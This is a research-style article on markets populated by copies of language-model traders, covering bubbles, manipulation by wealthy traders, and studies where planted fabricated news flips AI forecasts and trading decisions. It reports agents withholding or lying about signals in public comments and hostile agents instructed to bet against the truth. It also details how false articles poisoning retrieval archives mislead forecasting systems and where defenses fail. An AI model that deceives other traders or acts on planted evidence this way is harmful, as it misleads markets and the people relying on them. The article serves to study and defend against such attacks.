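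Some of the markets allowed public comments, so the agents could have solved the problem easily by stating their signals truthfully. But allowing comments did not improve accuracy. The agents often kept their signals to themselves. Their private notes averaged 83.5 words and their public comments 40, and in many comments they wrote only that "analysis" favored one side. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified each comment as revealing the agent's signal, withholding it or lying about it.

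Chen and colleagues' theory of bluffing shows that withholding a signal can be a good strategy for someone who will trade again. But the agents did not seem to plan across rounds. Telling them to maximize profit over all rounds, instead of just the current one, had no clear effect on their comments. An agent has nothing to lose by revealing its signal on its last turn, yet the first and second agents were not noticeably more open then. The only exception was a weak effect for the first agent in six-round markets.

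Comments became more truthful in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in nine-round markets, where the agent trading in rounds 3 and 6 still had reason to keep quiet. Galanis suggests that the agents treated these rounds as likely endings instead of working backward from the actual final round. The third agent always traded in these rounds, so its position may also have contributed. These agents seem poorly equipped for the multi-round bluffs that theory allows. That removes one source of manipulation within the market, but it doesn't protect the market from an outsider who plans ahead.

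### Copies in asset markets

Other researchers have put LLM agents into markets where nobody has private information and everyone can calculate what the asset is worth. These experiments test whether copies keep the price near that value, but not whether they can combine different private information.

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) ran markets with 20 copies of the same model. Each share paid an average dividend of 0.70 per period, cash earned 5 percent interest, and shares were worth 14 at the end. The right price was therefore 0.70/0.05, or 14, throughout. Human traders in similar markets often produce bubbles, in which the price climbs far above the right price and then crashes.

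In markets where every trader was a copy of the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o kept the price close to the right value of 14, with a root-mean-square error of about 1. The error was about 5 for GPT-3.5 and about 21 for the average price in 19 human markets. Copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro let the price fall well below 14 before it recovered, although any of them could have profited by buying shares and keeping them. In mixed markets with four copies of each of six models, the price stayed near 14 in two runs, and a bubble formed in the third.

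Later results are less reassuring. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that prices on average rose above the asset's value and then fell back, both in single-model markets and in markets that mixed models. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested agents in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both post offers, and found that prices converged to the competitive level less well than in human markets.

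Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a market where six agents don't trade but forecast the next price. If f is their average forecast, the price is

p = (f + 3) / 1.05

where 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5 percent. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also the asset's real value. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so a shared mistake nearly makes itself true. A prediction market on an election doesn't work this way, because the vote decides what the contract pays.

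Copies of GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash kept the price at or near 60. Copies of four other models produced a bubble every time, with the price staying above 300 for at least three periods. Of the 15 models, 14 either always or never formed bubbles. The copies' forecasts usually differed somewhat, but the differences rarely changed the result.

Mixing models made the outcome less predictable. Saxena and colleagues combined six models, only two of which formed bubbles on their own, and got a bubble in about half of 50 runs. They tested only one mixture, so the result doesn't show that mixed markets are generally unstable.

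The researchers also put one Gemini 3 Flash agent in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, a model whose own markets always formed bubbles. Gemini began by forecasting 60 but soon started predicting what the others would forecast. It earned about 536 per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents, and the bubbles grew and burst faster than in markets with only Qwen agents. Gemini had an unusual advantage, because it sometimes referred to the price formula, which the researchers had not given it. It may have learned the formula from descriptions of the original human experiment.

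A better model therefore made money by following the copies' mistake instead of correcting it. The rules encouraged this by paying for accurate forecasts of the next price, not the asset's real value. A prediction-market trader who holds a contract until it settles is paid for being right about the event, but one who plans to sell earlier can also profit by following a false price.

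## Can a trader with money push the price in a market of copies?

A trader who wants to hold the price at a false level has to outlast everyone who bets against it. When all the other traders run on one model, their ability to correct the price depends on their combined money and shared beliefs, including how much weight they give to the price itself, and hardly at all on how many of them there are.

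### One trader with a pooled budget

An LMSR market maker charges for the distance the price moves, however many orders it takes. In the earlier example with b at 100, bringing the price back from 0.60 to 0.30 cost about 69. One copy can spend the 69, or a hundred copies can spend 0.69 each, and the result is the same. If the copies have only W between them, they can lower a price of p to

p · e^(−W/b)

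With 50 they would get from 0.60 to 0.36 and then run out. Doubling the number of copies without adding money changes nothing.

A manipulator who keeps pushing the price up can use up the copies' cash. Each push from 0.30 to 0.60 costs 56, and each correction costs 69 because "no" shares cost more than "yes" shares at most of these prices. Neither side gets its cash back until the contract settles, so copies with 690 can undo only ten pushes, which cost the manipulator 560. The copies expect to earn 18.4 on each correction, but they can't spend that profit on an eleventh correction before the contract settles.

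All this assumes that the copies are right. If the evidence supports 0.30 but every copy believes 0.60, the first copy to trade buys until the price is 0.60, and the others see nothing to gain by moving it, so the price is wrong even without a manipulator. A better informed outsider can push the price back down to 0.30, but the copies will think that is too low and buy until it reaches 0.60 again or their money runs out. The outsider expects to earn 18.4 each time it does this, but needs 69 in cash.

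There is some evidence that copies correct a price when they know the fair value. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market in one asset whose fair value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The traders were noise traders and copies of one model, and the copies could see the fair value. As copies replaced noise traders, the price followed the fair value more closely. With only copies left, its average distance from fair value was 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The price stayed closer to fair value with models that bought or sold more for a given mispricing.

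Part of this improvement would have happened anyway, since each noise trader who left reduced the noise. No one in these markets tried to hold the price at a false level. When Ross and colleagues added comments that the displayed value was too high, the copies made the price less accurate.

### Bettors who stake part of their wealth

So far the copies have cared only about expected profit, so they would bet everything they had on a small mispricing. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, study more cautious traders. A Kelly bettor stakes whatever fraction of their wealth makes that wealth grow fastest over many bets. Someone who believes q and sees a price p below q stakes the fraction (q − p)/(1 − p) on "yes". If p is above q, they stake (p − q)/p on "no". Either way, a bettor with wealth w ends up with

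w · (q − p) / (p(1 − p))

"yes" shares, where a negative number means "no" shares. These traders bet against each other without a market maker, so the "yes" and "no" shares have to balance. The sum of w · (q − p) over all traders must therefore be zero. If w is each trader's share of the total wealth, this gives

p = sum of w · q

The price is the average belief, weighted by wealth.

Suppose a manipulator has 20 percent of the wealth and bets as if the chance of an event were 0.90, while copies with the other 80 percent estimate it at 0.30. The price is 0.2 · 0.90 + 0.8 · 0.30, or 0.42. The number of copies sharing that 80 percent doesn't affect the price.

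The manipulator can push the price to 0.42, or to 0.44 by staking everything, because the copies are cautious. At 0.42 the manipulator stakes 83 percent of their wealth, while the copies stake only 29 percent of theirs. If the copies cared only about expected profit, they could hold the price at 0.30 with less than 60 percent of their money, even against a manipulator who staked everything.

Deference to price, which slowed corrections in Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, also makes this push more effective. Suppose copies give the price a weight of d and their own estimate, c, a weight of 1 − d. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that such a trader bets exactly like a trader who ignores the price but has only 1 − d times as much wealth. With w as the manipulator's share of the wealth and T as the belief they bet on, the price is

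p = [w · T + (1 − w)(1 − d) · c] / [w + (1 − w)(1 − d)]

If d is 0.5, this is (0.18 + 0.12)/(0.20 + 0.40), or 0.50. The last column below gives the manipulator's expected loss if 0.30 is the right probability.

| Weight copies give the price | Manipulator's effective share of wealth | Price | Expected loss, as a share of the manipulator's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.42 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.50 | 32% |
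| 0.8 | 56% | 0.63 | 38% |
| 0.95 | 83% | 0.80 | 31% |

From the first row to the third, the distortion nearly triples while the expected loss rises by about 60 percent. In the last row even the total loss is lower, because the copies hardly bet against the manipulator.

A manipulator who pushes the price in one market after another will usually run out of money. When a contract settles, a Kelly bettor's wealth is multiplied by q/p if the event happened and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it didn't. At a price of 0.42, the manipulator's share of wealth falls from 20 percent to 3.4 percent if the event doesn't happen, which has a 70 percent chance. The same tactic then moves the next price only to 0.32. If the event does happen, the share rises to 43 percent and the next price is 0.56.

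Beygelzimer and colleagues prove a limit on the total damage, measured in log loss, which is −ln of the probability a forecast gave to what happened. Over any number of markets, the price's total log loss can exceed that of the copies by at most ln(1/0.8), or 0.22. Moving one price from 0.30 to 0.42 already adds 0.19 if the event doesn't happen. The bound assumes that the copies ignore the price and that nobody adds money, but a manipulator with an outside incentive has a reason to bring in new money for each market. The bound also compares the price only with the copies' own forecasts, so it doesn't rule out a bad price if those forecasts are bad.

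### How far do language models defer to a price?

According to Beygelzimer and colleagues, if a trader's belief rests on t independent observations, and the trader thinks the market price reflects t′ others, the trader should give the price a weight of t′/(t + t′). A copy with 10 observations that thinks the price reflects 40 more should give it a weight of 0.8. But if the other traders are copies that have seen the same 10 observations, the price contains nothing new except what outsiders have added, so a habit of deference that works well in human markets would be a mistake.

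Several studies have included a market price in a language model's prompt. In *Forecasting Future Language*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1 about 856 Kalshi contracts on whether a company would use a particular word in its next earnings call. With only news and the transcript of the previous call, the model had a Brier score of 0.199. Adding the price to the prompt as one more fact improved the score to 0.167. Also telling the model to start from the price and revise it improved the score to 0.147, still slightly worse than the price alone, which scored 0.140. With that instruction, the model and the market favored different outcomes in only 70 cases, and the market was closer to the truth in 42. The results suggest that an agent's owner can change how much the agent defers to the price by rewording the prompt.

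*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) also reports that most models stayed close to the Kalshi price when it was in the prompt, though their forecasts were usually less extreme. In a sample of 100 events, models that saw only market data did almost as well as models that also saw news.

A competent forecaster would often end up near a good price, so staying close to one doesn't prove deference. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) comes closer to testing for deference, although it uses analysts' forecasts instead of a market price. Language models predicted companies' earnings per share with and without seeing the analysts' consensus. Seeing the consensus moved their predictions toward it, raising the share within the analysts' range from 41.1 to 59.5 percent, but also made them less accurate.

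*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that the best combination of an AI system's forecasts and prices from liquid markets gave the prices about two thirds of the weight. On a different set of questions, where the system beat the market, including the prices did not improve the forecasts. If the copies in the example above gave the price a weight of two thirds, the manipulator would move the price to 0.56.

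None of these studies gave a model a false price. A direct test would be to ask a model the same question twice, once with a price of 0.30 and once with a price of 0.50. If its answer rose by 0.10, the weight it puts on the price would be 0.5.

### Whales in a simulated election market

Smart and colleagues simulated an election market with 100 bettors and one "whale", a trader with a large budget and a fixed opinion. The bettors received noisy private signals about the true value and revised their opinions each period. The whale valued the contract at 0.60, which was 0.10 too high. It needed about 40 percent of all the money, or 67 times the average bettor's budget, to cause a meaningful error in the price.

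That threshold is so high partly because the whale's opinion was only slightly wrong. By their own formula, the price settles at an error of

whale's share of the money × whale's error

which is the wealth-weighted average again. With 40 percent of the money and an error of 0.10, the whale moves the price by 0.04. A whale that bet as if the contract were worth 0.90 would need only 10 percent of the money to do the same.

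The formula also assumes that the errors in the other bettors' signals are independent, so that the bettors are right on average. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) gives a more general version in which the price's error is the average of all the traders' errors, weighted by their stakes. An error that copies share doesn't cancel out in that average. In a similar test, Smart and colleagues gave all their bettors the same bias, and the price became less accurate as the bias grew. Large changes in the bettors' risk aversion or in the spread of their budgets made little difference.

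When the copies are wrong, a manipulator can accidentally make the price more accurate. In the example where the copies believe the probability is 0.30 and the manipulator moves the price to 0.42, the error falls from 0.20 to 0.08 if the right probability is 0.50, but rises from 0.20 to 0.32 if it is 0.10.

Smart and colleagues also tested herding, their term for deference to price. In markets where a whale had 30 percent of the money, low and moderate herding had little effect on how quickly the price recovered from a shock. When bettors deferred to the price completely, it recovered more slowly and oscillated.

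Their equations imply a larger effect if the price itself adjusts slowly. Suppose it moves a tenth of the way toward the bettors' average opinion each period, and bettors who don't herd give 30 percent of the weight to their previous opinion and 70 percent to the new signal. A one-time error then halves about every 7 periods if nobody herds, about every 18 if bettors give the price a weight of 0.5, and about every 50 if they give it a weight of 0.8. Slow learning had less effect in the simulations, where the price stayed accurate until bettors gave more than about 80 percent of the weight to their previous opinion.

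### Hostile copies

Begin and colleagues put hostile agents into their markets of ten Llama copies. They told honest agents to find the true answer and bet on it, and hostile agents to find it and bet against it. For comparison, they had agents debate the questions, and the hostile ones argued for the answer they thought was false. A single honest agent was right 70.2 percent of the time.

| Honest agents | Hostile agents | Accuracy of the market | Accuracy of the debate |
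|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6 ± 5.2% | 74.0 ± 2.3% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2 ± 6.7% | 67.3 ± 4.7% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8 ± 2.7% | 50.0 ± 11.3% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6 ± 5.7% | 44.0 ± 4.5% |

Debate outperformed the market when most agents were honest, but the market did better when most were hostile. Begin and colleagues suggest that misleading arguments spread quickly in a debate, whereas the LMSR makes it expensive to overturn a price near 0 or 1.

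But these agents were poor manipulators. Without access to the correct answers, they could only bet against the answers the model judged correct. On the 30 percent of questions that the model gets wrong, a hostile agent that follows its instructions therefore bets on the correct answer. Nine such agents, with 90 percent of the starting money, should have lowered the market's accuracy to about 30 percent, but it stayed near 60 percent. Going from five hostile agents to nine made no visible difference.

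One reason is that the hostile agents often didn't follow the instruction. If they had always reversed their answers, the correlation between their errors and the honest agents' errors would have been about −0.70, the negative of the correlation between honest agents. It was −0.33, roughly as expected if they reversed their answers three times in four. Each hostile agent would then back the truth about 40 percent of the time, close to the debate's 44 percent accuracy with nine hostile agents.

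That still leaves the market about 16 points above the debate. The most likely explanation is that the hostile agents went broke. Money carried over from one question to the next, and the agents reported confidence of 0.9 to 1.0 whether or not they were right. At a price of 0.50, they therefore staked 40 to 50 percent of their money on a single trade. If each agent made one even-odds bet of half its money per question, and honest agents won 70 percent of the time and hostile ones 40 percent, then after about seven questions the one honest agent would typically have more money than all nine hostile agents together. If this is what happened, the experiment shows that a market can ruin manipulators who have no other source of money, but a campaign's backer could deposit more.

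Begin and colleagues also tested a rule under which the program cancelled a hostile agent's bet whenever the true answer's price was above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.65, accuracy rose from 55.2 to 77.2 percent in markets with eight hostile agents, and from 58.4 to 75.2 percent in markets with nine. The program cancelled about 45 percent of the hostile agents' bets. Begin and colleagues call this self-deterrence and attribute it to the cost of moving a price that is already high.

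The program used the answer key to decide when hostile agents were deterred, and the agents themselves received the same prompt as before. It kept hostile agents out when the market was confidently right and let them trade when the market was wrong, which is when they were most likely to bet on the correct answer by accident. This could explain why these markets did slightly better than the all-honest ones, which were right 68 to 70 percent of the time, although the margins of error overlap. With a threshold of 0.40, the program cancelled 87 percent of the hostile bets and accuracy was still 73 to 75 percent, so the improvement came mostly from removing the hostile agents.

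The argument about cost is sound in itself. With b at 100, pushing a correct price of 0.95 down to 0.50 has an expected cost of 49.5, while pushing a correct price of 0.65 down to 0.50 has an expected cost of 4.6. A manipulator who gains 20 from a price of 0.50 would make the second push but not the first. To test whether the cost deters agents, an experimenter would have to offer them such a gain, show them the cost and let them choose.

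### Would copies pay for better information?

By Hanson and Oprea's theorem, manipulators can make a price more accurate by making research profitable, but only if the other traders are right on average about what manipulators want. Copies are likely to make the same guess about this, so their errors wouldn't cancel out as people's might. If every trader is a copy, probably none will have a better guess to profit from, at least until there are past markets to learn from.

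The theorem also requires traders with enough money to absorb the manipulator's orders, and copies have as much money as their owners give them. Copies are less certain to acquire new information. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, pointed out that if prices revealed everything, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it. Some traders must therefore be informed and others not, with prices just noisy enough for the informed traders' profits to cover the cost of their research.

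Identical traders have trouble dividing up these roles. In Kyle's market, a private poll that costs 3 is worth buying if only one trader buys it, but not if two do, because each would make only 2.4 from trading. But a hundred copies with the same prompt and data will tend to make the same decision. If they all buy the poll, they pay 300 in total to share a trading profit of 1. If none buys it, the price contains no new information.

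The copies could solve this by choosing at random. Suppose, as before, that the market makers can tell how many traders have bought the poll. In equilibrium, each of the hundred copies buys it with a probability of about 1 percent, and in about 36 percent of markets nobody does. If a manipulator doubles the noise, that probability rises to nearly 3 percent, and the share of markets without a buyer falls to about 6 percent. So Hanson and Oprea's mechanism still works, but only if the copies randomize at the right rate. Sampling makes their choices somewhat random, but there is no reason to expect it to produce that rate.

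A single owner of all hundred copies could buy the poll once and share it, but that doesn't help when the copies belong to competing owners. Galanis also cites a 2018 study by Weller, which found that algorithmic trading can reduce how much information traders gather. Even when a copy buys a poll, it will probably misread it the same way any other copy would.

### Position limits, subsidies and outside traders

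A position limit caps how much one account can bet. Suppose a hundred copies have 80 each and the manipulator has 2,000, or 20 percent of the total. A cap of 80 per account reduces the manipulator's share to 1 percent, and the price falls from 0.42 to 0.31. But a strict cap also limits how far an informed outsider can correct the copies' shared belief. If the right probability is 0.90 and only the trader with 2,000 knows it, the price is still 0.31.

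A cap also works only if one person can't open many accounts. According to Smart and colleagues, PredictIt limited traders to $3,500 per market in 2025. For the 2024 presidential election, Kalshi advertised that it could handle trades of up to $7 million per contract for individuals and $100 million for large firms. Polymarket has no binding cap and lets people trade under pseudonyms. Smart and colleagues recommend that regulators consider limiting the size of trades or budgets in election markets.

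An operator can instead subsidize the market by choosing a larger b, which makes both manipulation and correction more expensive. Suppose the copies have 200 between them. If b is 100, they can fully undo a push from 0.30 to 0.60. If b is 1,000, the manipulator has to spend 560 on the same push, but the copies can bring the price back only to 0.49. The larger subsidy therefore helps if the manipulator can't afford the 560, but otherwise it leaves the price further from 0.30.

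A subsidy also buys little information from copies that all know the same things. If the market opens at 0.50 with b at 100 and the copies correctly believe 0.30, the first copy to trade expects to earn 8.2 and the others expect to earn nothing. The operator could get the same forecast more cheaply by asking the model once.

Outside traders help more, because they may know something the copies don't. Galanis describes a study by Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) of real markets that used the LMSR. Only a small minority of the traders were informed, but markets with informed traders produced better forecasts than markets without them.

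Outsiders' influence also grows if the copies keep making the same mistake. Suppose the right probability in each of a series of markets is 0.60, the copies believe 0.30, and outsiders who believe 0.60 start with 20 percent of the wealth. If everyone is a Kelly bettor and keeps their winnings, the first price is 0.36. The outsiders will typically have half the wealth after about seven markets, which puts the price at 0.45, and four fifths after about fourteen, which puts it at 0.54. It takes longer if the copies' owners keep adding money. In a market on a single election, outsiders have no time to build up winnings, so they have to start with enough money to outbid the copies.

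## Can false news move every copy at once?

When a manipulator buys a contract up to a false price, the copies' forecasts still match the old price, so they expect to profit by selling. Planted evidence, which is false material that someone publishes to mislead forecasters, changes the forecasts that would otherwise have led the copies to correct the price. Copies that read the same sources change their forecasts together.

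Suppose the correct probability is 0.30, every copy estimates it correctly, and the liquidity parameter b is 100. A planted report then raises every copy's estimate to 0.60. The first copy to trade pays 56 to buy shares until the price reaches 0.60, so the manipulator doesn't have to buy any.

Traders who don't believe the report can still limit how far it moves the price. If everyone is a Kelly bettor, the price is the average belief weighted by wealth. If copies with 80 percent of the wealth raise their belief to 0.60 and outsiders with the rest stay at 0.30, the price is 0.54. To reach that price with money alone while everyone else stayed at 0.30, a manipulator who bet as if the chance were 0.90 would need 40 percent of all the wealth.

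Copies that defer to the price bet less on their own estimates. This helped the manipulator who used money, because those estimates were right, but it limits the effect of false news, which makes the estimates wrong. If copies give the price a weight of 0.5 and the outsiders ignore the price, it settles at 0.50 instead of 0.54. At a weight of 0.8, it settles at 0.43. Deference only helps if the outsiders don't believe the report. If every trader believes it, the price still goes to 0.60.

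A manipulator can also profit from planted evidence by trading in the market itself, and so needs no outside incentive. Someone who buys 20 "yes" shares just before the report appears pays about 6.4. Once the copies have pushed the price to 0.60, the shares sell for about 11.5, a profit of 5.1 whatever the outcome. In the two-coin game, Alice had to lose 40.5 on a misleading trade before she could profit from it, but here the copies make the misleading trade with their own money.

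### One false article in view

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, measured how often a false article changes a forecast. They used 308 settled questions on sports, politics and economic releases, mostly from prediction markets, and 183 questions on stock returns. For each question they assembled an archive of genuine news from the two weeks before the forecast date and had a language model write a false article favoring one answer. On the market questions, the false article usually favored the answer that was less likely according to market prices. They kept all the articles in private archives.

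In the first test, the researchers gave the forecaster the false article directly, along with four genuine passages. Of the forecasts that had opposed the article's direction beforehand, 82 percent switched sides on the stock questions and 74 percent on the market questions. Rates for individual models ranged from 75 to 97 percent on stock questions and from 73 to 77 percent on market questions. Four models (GPT-5.6, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash) answered both kinds of question, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered only the stock questions.

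Some forecasts would have switched without the false news. When the researchers ran the stock questions again, 17 percent of the opposing forecasts reversed, because many predicted returns were close to zero. On market questions where the forecaster never saw the article, the figure was 5 percent. The reversal rate also doesn't show how far a market price would move, since a change from 0.48 to 0.52 counts as much as one from 0.20 to 0.80.

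As a control, Zhang and Stadie put a genuine article in the same position. It flipped 17 percent of market forecasts, compared with 52 percent for the false article, and 22 percent of stock decisions, compared with 64 percent. The genuine article therefore had about a third of the false one's effect. But the control articles were ordinary news, and a true report of an equally important event should flip forecasts just as often. The comparison therefore shows that models respond strongly to important claims, whether true or false.

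The models could not reliably tell false articles from genuine ones. When Zhang and Stadie showed them one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated, the models flagged 98 percent of the false articles but also 46 percent of the genuine passages. When told that exactly one of five passages was false, they identified it 94 percent of the time. But a forecaster has no such hint, and only 4 to 6 percent of the explanations the models gave with their forecasts included any doubt about whether the event had happened.

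Contradictory reports didn't make the models cautious either. When two false articles pointed in opposite directions, the models mentioned the conflict in 83 percent of their 614 explanations but committed to a direction in all of them. The second article never denied the first, so the experiment doesn't show how models would respond once a hoax had been exposed.

### Systems that search for themselves

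A false article has no direct effect on a forecaster that never finds it. In a second test, Zhang and Stadie added the article to the archive and let each system search as usual. They rebuilt two deployed systems from published descriptions. In the AIA Forecaster, ten agents search separately and a supervisor reviews their forecasts. xAI's Grok system averages eight separate forecasts. The researchers compared both with a forecaster that searches once and makes one forecast.

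In the two larger systems, at least one agent found the article in about 90 percent of runs. The simple forecaster found it in 17 percent of runs on stocks and in 23 to 33 percent on the other subjects. Many agents using different search terms find more of the news, including false articles.

The table shows the share of opposing forecasts that reversed. The simple forecaster in the first column was shown the article, while the systems in the other columns ran their own searches.

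| Subject | Simple forecaster, article in view | Simple forecaster, own search | AIA Forecaster, own search | Grok system, own search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 80% | 33% | 33% | 41% |
| Sports | 51% | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| Politics | 88% | 31% | 63% | 74% |
| Economic releases | 83% | 30% | 46% | 57% |

The stock figures in the last three columns overstate the article's effect, because 20 percent of the simple forecaster's opposing stock forecasts reversed even when its search missed the article. The figures for politics are more worrying because very few market forecasts reverse without the article.

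Averaging ten agents barely reduced the article's effect, as the formula for correlated errors predicts. When every agent saw the article, a single AIA agent changed its decision on a stock question 39 percent of the time, and the whole system did so 34 percent of the time. Each agent resisted better than the simple forecaster, which changed its decision 60 percent of the time, but Zhang and Stadie attribute most of that difference to the agents' wider reading. The false article was one of about 22 passages for each agent and one of five for the simple forecaster. This advantage disappeared when Grok 4.20 was the underlying model, with the AIA design reversing 96 percent of opposing forecasts and a single Grok forecast reversing 97 percent.

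In 29 percent of runs with the article in view, the AIA supervisor flagged that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But it could replace the agents' average only when it was highly confident, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. When the system did its own searches, the supervisor replaced their average in 15 of 180 runs, and in 11 of those it moved the forecast toward the false article.

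The 90 percent figure comes from archives of about 3,000 to 4,500 passages, far smaller than the web, so a false article might be harder to find in practice. On questions about whether a price would pass a certain level, the article turned up only 5 percent of the time because many genuine price reports ranked above it. In a separate set of stock questions, seeing the article reversed 72 percent of opposing forecasts about the next 7 days but 54 percent of those about the next 30, so contracts that settle soon may be more exposed to false news.

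### Why average accuracy hid the harm

The false article didn't make forecasts worse on Zhang and Stadie's stock questions, so an operator watching for a drop in accuracy might not notice the manipulation. The simple forecaster got the direction right 48 percent of the time without the article and 52 percent of the time with it, a difference within the margin of error.

The average combined two large, opposite changes. Accuracy fell from 50 to 15 percent when the article pointed the wrong way and rose from 46 to 86 percent when it pointed the right way. The forecaster had mostly adopted the article's guess about the stock's direction. Those guesses were right about half the time, as expected, so the gains and losses canceled out.

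Manipulation through false reports would be easier to detect in a long series of prediction markets. If a contract's right probability is 0.30, a report favoring "yes" will point the right way only three times in ten. Moving the forecast from 0.30 to 0.60 worsens its expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.30, a difference that can be detected over enough questions. The outcome of a single election market provides almost no evidence either way. Average accuracy can even improve under manipulation if the false reports happen to offset a bias that the forecasters already had.

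Lu and Zhang observed both patterns in *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026). They planted five false articles per question in the archive of a forecaster based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. Articles that favored "no" improved its Brier score from 0.250 to 0.217, because it had been too inclined to predict "yes" and 85 percent of the events didn't happen. When the articles always opposed the forecaster's own view, its score worsened to 0.346, and the score of a more cautious version worsened from 0.184 to 0.372.

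### Small models and a large archive

Lu and Zhang's study also helps answer the objection that Zhang and Stadie's archives were too small. It used 500 settled questions and 17.4 million news articles. The forecasters' searches still found the planted articles 84 percent of the time, and the relevance rating step scored them higher than genuine ones.

With one false article per question, 56 percent of the forecasts that could switch to the side the article supported did so. With five false articles opposing the forecaster's view, between 69 and 73 percent switched. When the forecasts were repeated without any false articles, 12 percent switched. Balanced articles on the same topic also changed many forecasts. After Lu and Zhang subtracted that effect, the five false articles still added 41 to 54 percentage points to the share that switched.

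The effect carried over to another model family. Qwen-written articles favoring "yes" moved 76 percent of the eligible forecasts by Hermes-3, which is based on Llama, and raised its probabilities by an average of 0.13 more than balanced articles did. Someone planting a report doesn't need to know which model the forecasters use. The forecasts changed by almost the same amount whether the article carried the name of a major news agency or an obscure site.

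However, these forecasters were poor to begin with. Assigning every question a probability of 0.15 would have scored 0.127, better than any of them, and the market prices scored 0.074. Few people would trade on such forecasts. The study is most useful as evidence that false articles can be found in a very large archive, and Zhang and Stadie's results show that newer models still act on them.

Mixing models gives limited protection because different models can all read the same false report. Ross and colleagues divide agents' errors into a part shared by copies of one model, a part that comes from a shared environment, and a random part. If these have variances of 3, 1 and 6, for example, the error correlation is 0.40 between copies and 0.10 between different models. If a false report adds 10 to the environmental variance, the correlations rise to 0.70 and 0.55. Ten different models are then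 equivalent to 1.7 independent forecasters, down from 5.3.

### From forecasts to trades

A changed forecast matters to a market only if the agent trades on it. Wang and Saxena gave their stock-trading agent a fabricated news item along with each day's real news and compared its decision with the one it made without the item. The fabricated item changed the decision in 62 percent of 3,750 trials on 15 American stocks. In 150 repeated runs without a false item, the decision never changed.

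In another set of trials with invented events, 87 percent of the changed decisions went in the intended direction. An agent with $20,000 to spend committed about $16,000 after reading a false bullish item. A thousand such agents reading the same feed would together send about $16 million in buy orders.

Wang and Saxena also tested four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, presenting the false item as ordinary news. The models changed their decisions in 46 to 72 percent of trials. These rates are probably higher than usual, since they chose the twelve items that had worked best on their original agent. The success rate also depended on the agent's instructions, averaging 70 percent on five stocks when the instructions were aggressive and 28 percent when they were conservative.

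The evidence is mixed on whether a lot of other news dilutes a false item. When Wang and Saxena added up to 240 general market headlines to the feed, a single false item still changed the agent's decision in all 60 trials across three stocks. Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, replaced a tenth of the news articles in a trading system where several agents review each decision. Of the decisions that didn't already match the manipulator's aim, 19 to 22 percent switched to it. Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, found that false news lowered an agent's one-month return from 11.59 to 5.26 percent. An agent that followed a fixed procedure earned 5.83 percent with false news and held much less concentrated positions.

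In none of these studies could anyone trade against the error. Yan and colleagues, for example, replayed past prices, which stayed the same whatever the agent did. The results show how much the copies might buy or sell after reading false news, but not what the price would be after informed traders responded.

### What defenses achieve and cost

Zhang and Stadie tried two defenses. In the first, the model discarded any passage it classified as fabricated before making its forecast. This cut reversals from 74 to 23 percent, close to the rate without a false article. But the filter also discarded 34 percent of the genuine passages and, in a separate test, 47 percent of the genuine breaking news.

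The second defense divided the archive into eight parts, made a separate forecast from each and reported the median. One false article could then affect only one of the eight forecasts, and reversals fell from 82 to 14 percent. On days without false news, the defense changed 21 percent of decisions, compared with 9 percent from rerunning the original system.

Each defense failed against attacks adapted to it. Combining them worked better, but the largest attack in the study still had some effect. The combination needed 48 model calls per forecast instead of one, discarded 39 percent of genuine passages and changed 29 percent of ordinary decisions. It also requires a private archive that the operator can divide, which a system searching the open web doesn't have.

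Lu and Zhang found similar results when they tested three defenses: a list of approved publishers, a filter for machine-written text, and a method that makes a separate forecast from each article and takes the median. All three worked against a basic attack, but none was reliable against a more determined one. The median method also made ordinary forecasts more accurate, improving the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222. For stronger protection, they suggest verified proof of where an article came from and agreement among independent sources.

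The effect of false news also depends on how agents share information. When Wang and Saxena had three specialized agents report to a fourth, which summarized their views for the trader, false items changed only 9 percent of decisions. When the three agents debated each other, the rate was 74 percent, close to the 75 percent for a single agent. The summarizing agent tended to hedge, and the trader then took no action. In a debate, the agents' agreement seemed independent, although they had all read the same false item.

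A market could get some of the benefit of a divided archive if its copies used different sources. Suppose copies hold all the wealth, and only those with an eighth of it find the false report and raise their estimate from 0.30 to 0.60. The price then rises to just 0.34, and the other copies, whose estimate is still 0.30, have a reason to sell. But the copies' owners would have to choose different sources even though each wants the best one.

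### People also believe false news

In 2013, hackers posted a false report of an attack on the White House from the Associated Press's Twitter account. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). The paper also describes a false press release in 2000 that cut the value of the company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. In 2021, the price of the cryptocurrency Litecoin rose by about 30 percent on a false report of a partnership with Walmart, before Walmart denied it.

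These cases show that shared belief in false news isn't unique to AI, but they don't measure how many people believed the reports. Automated systems did some of the selling in 2013, and every share sold after the Emulex release had a buyer, who may not have believed it.

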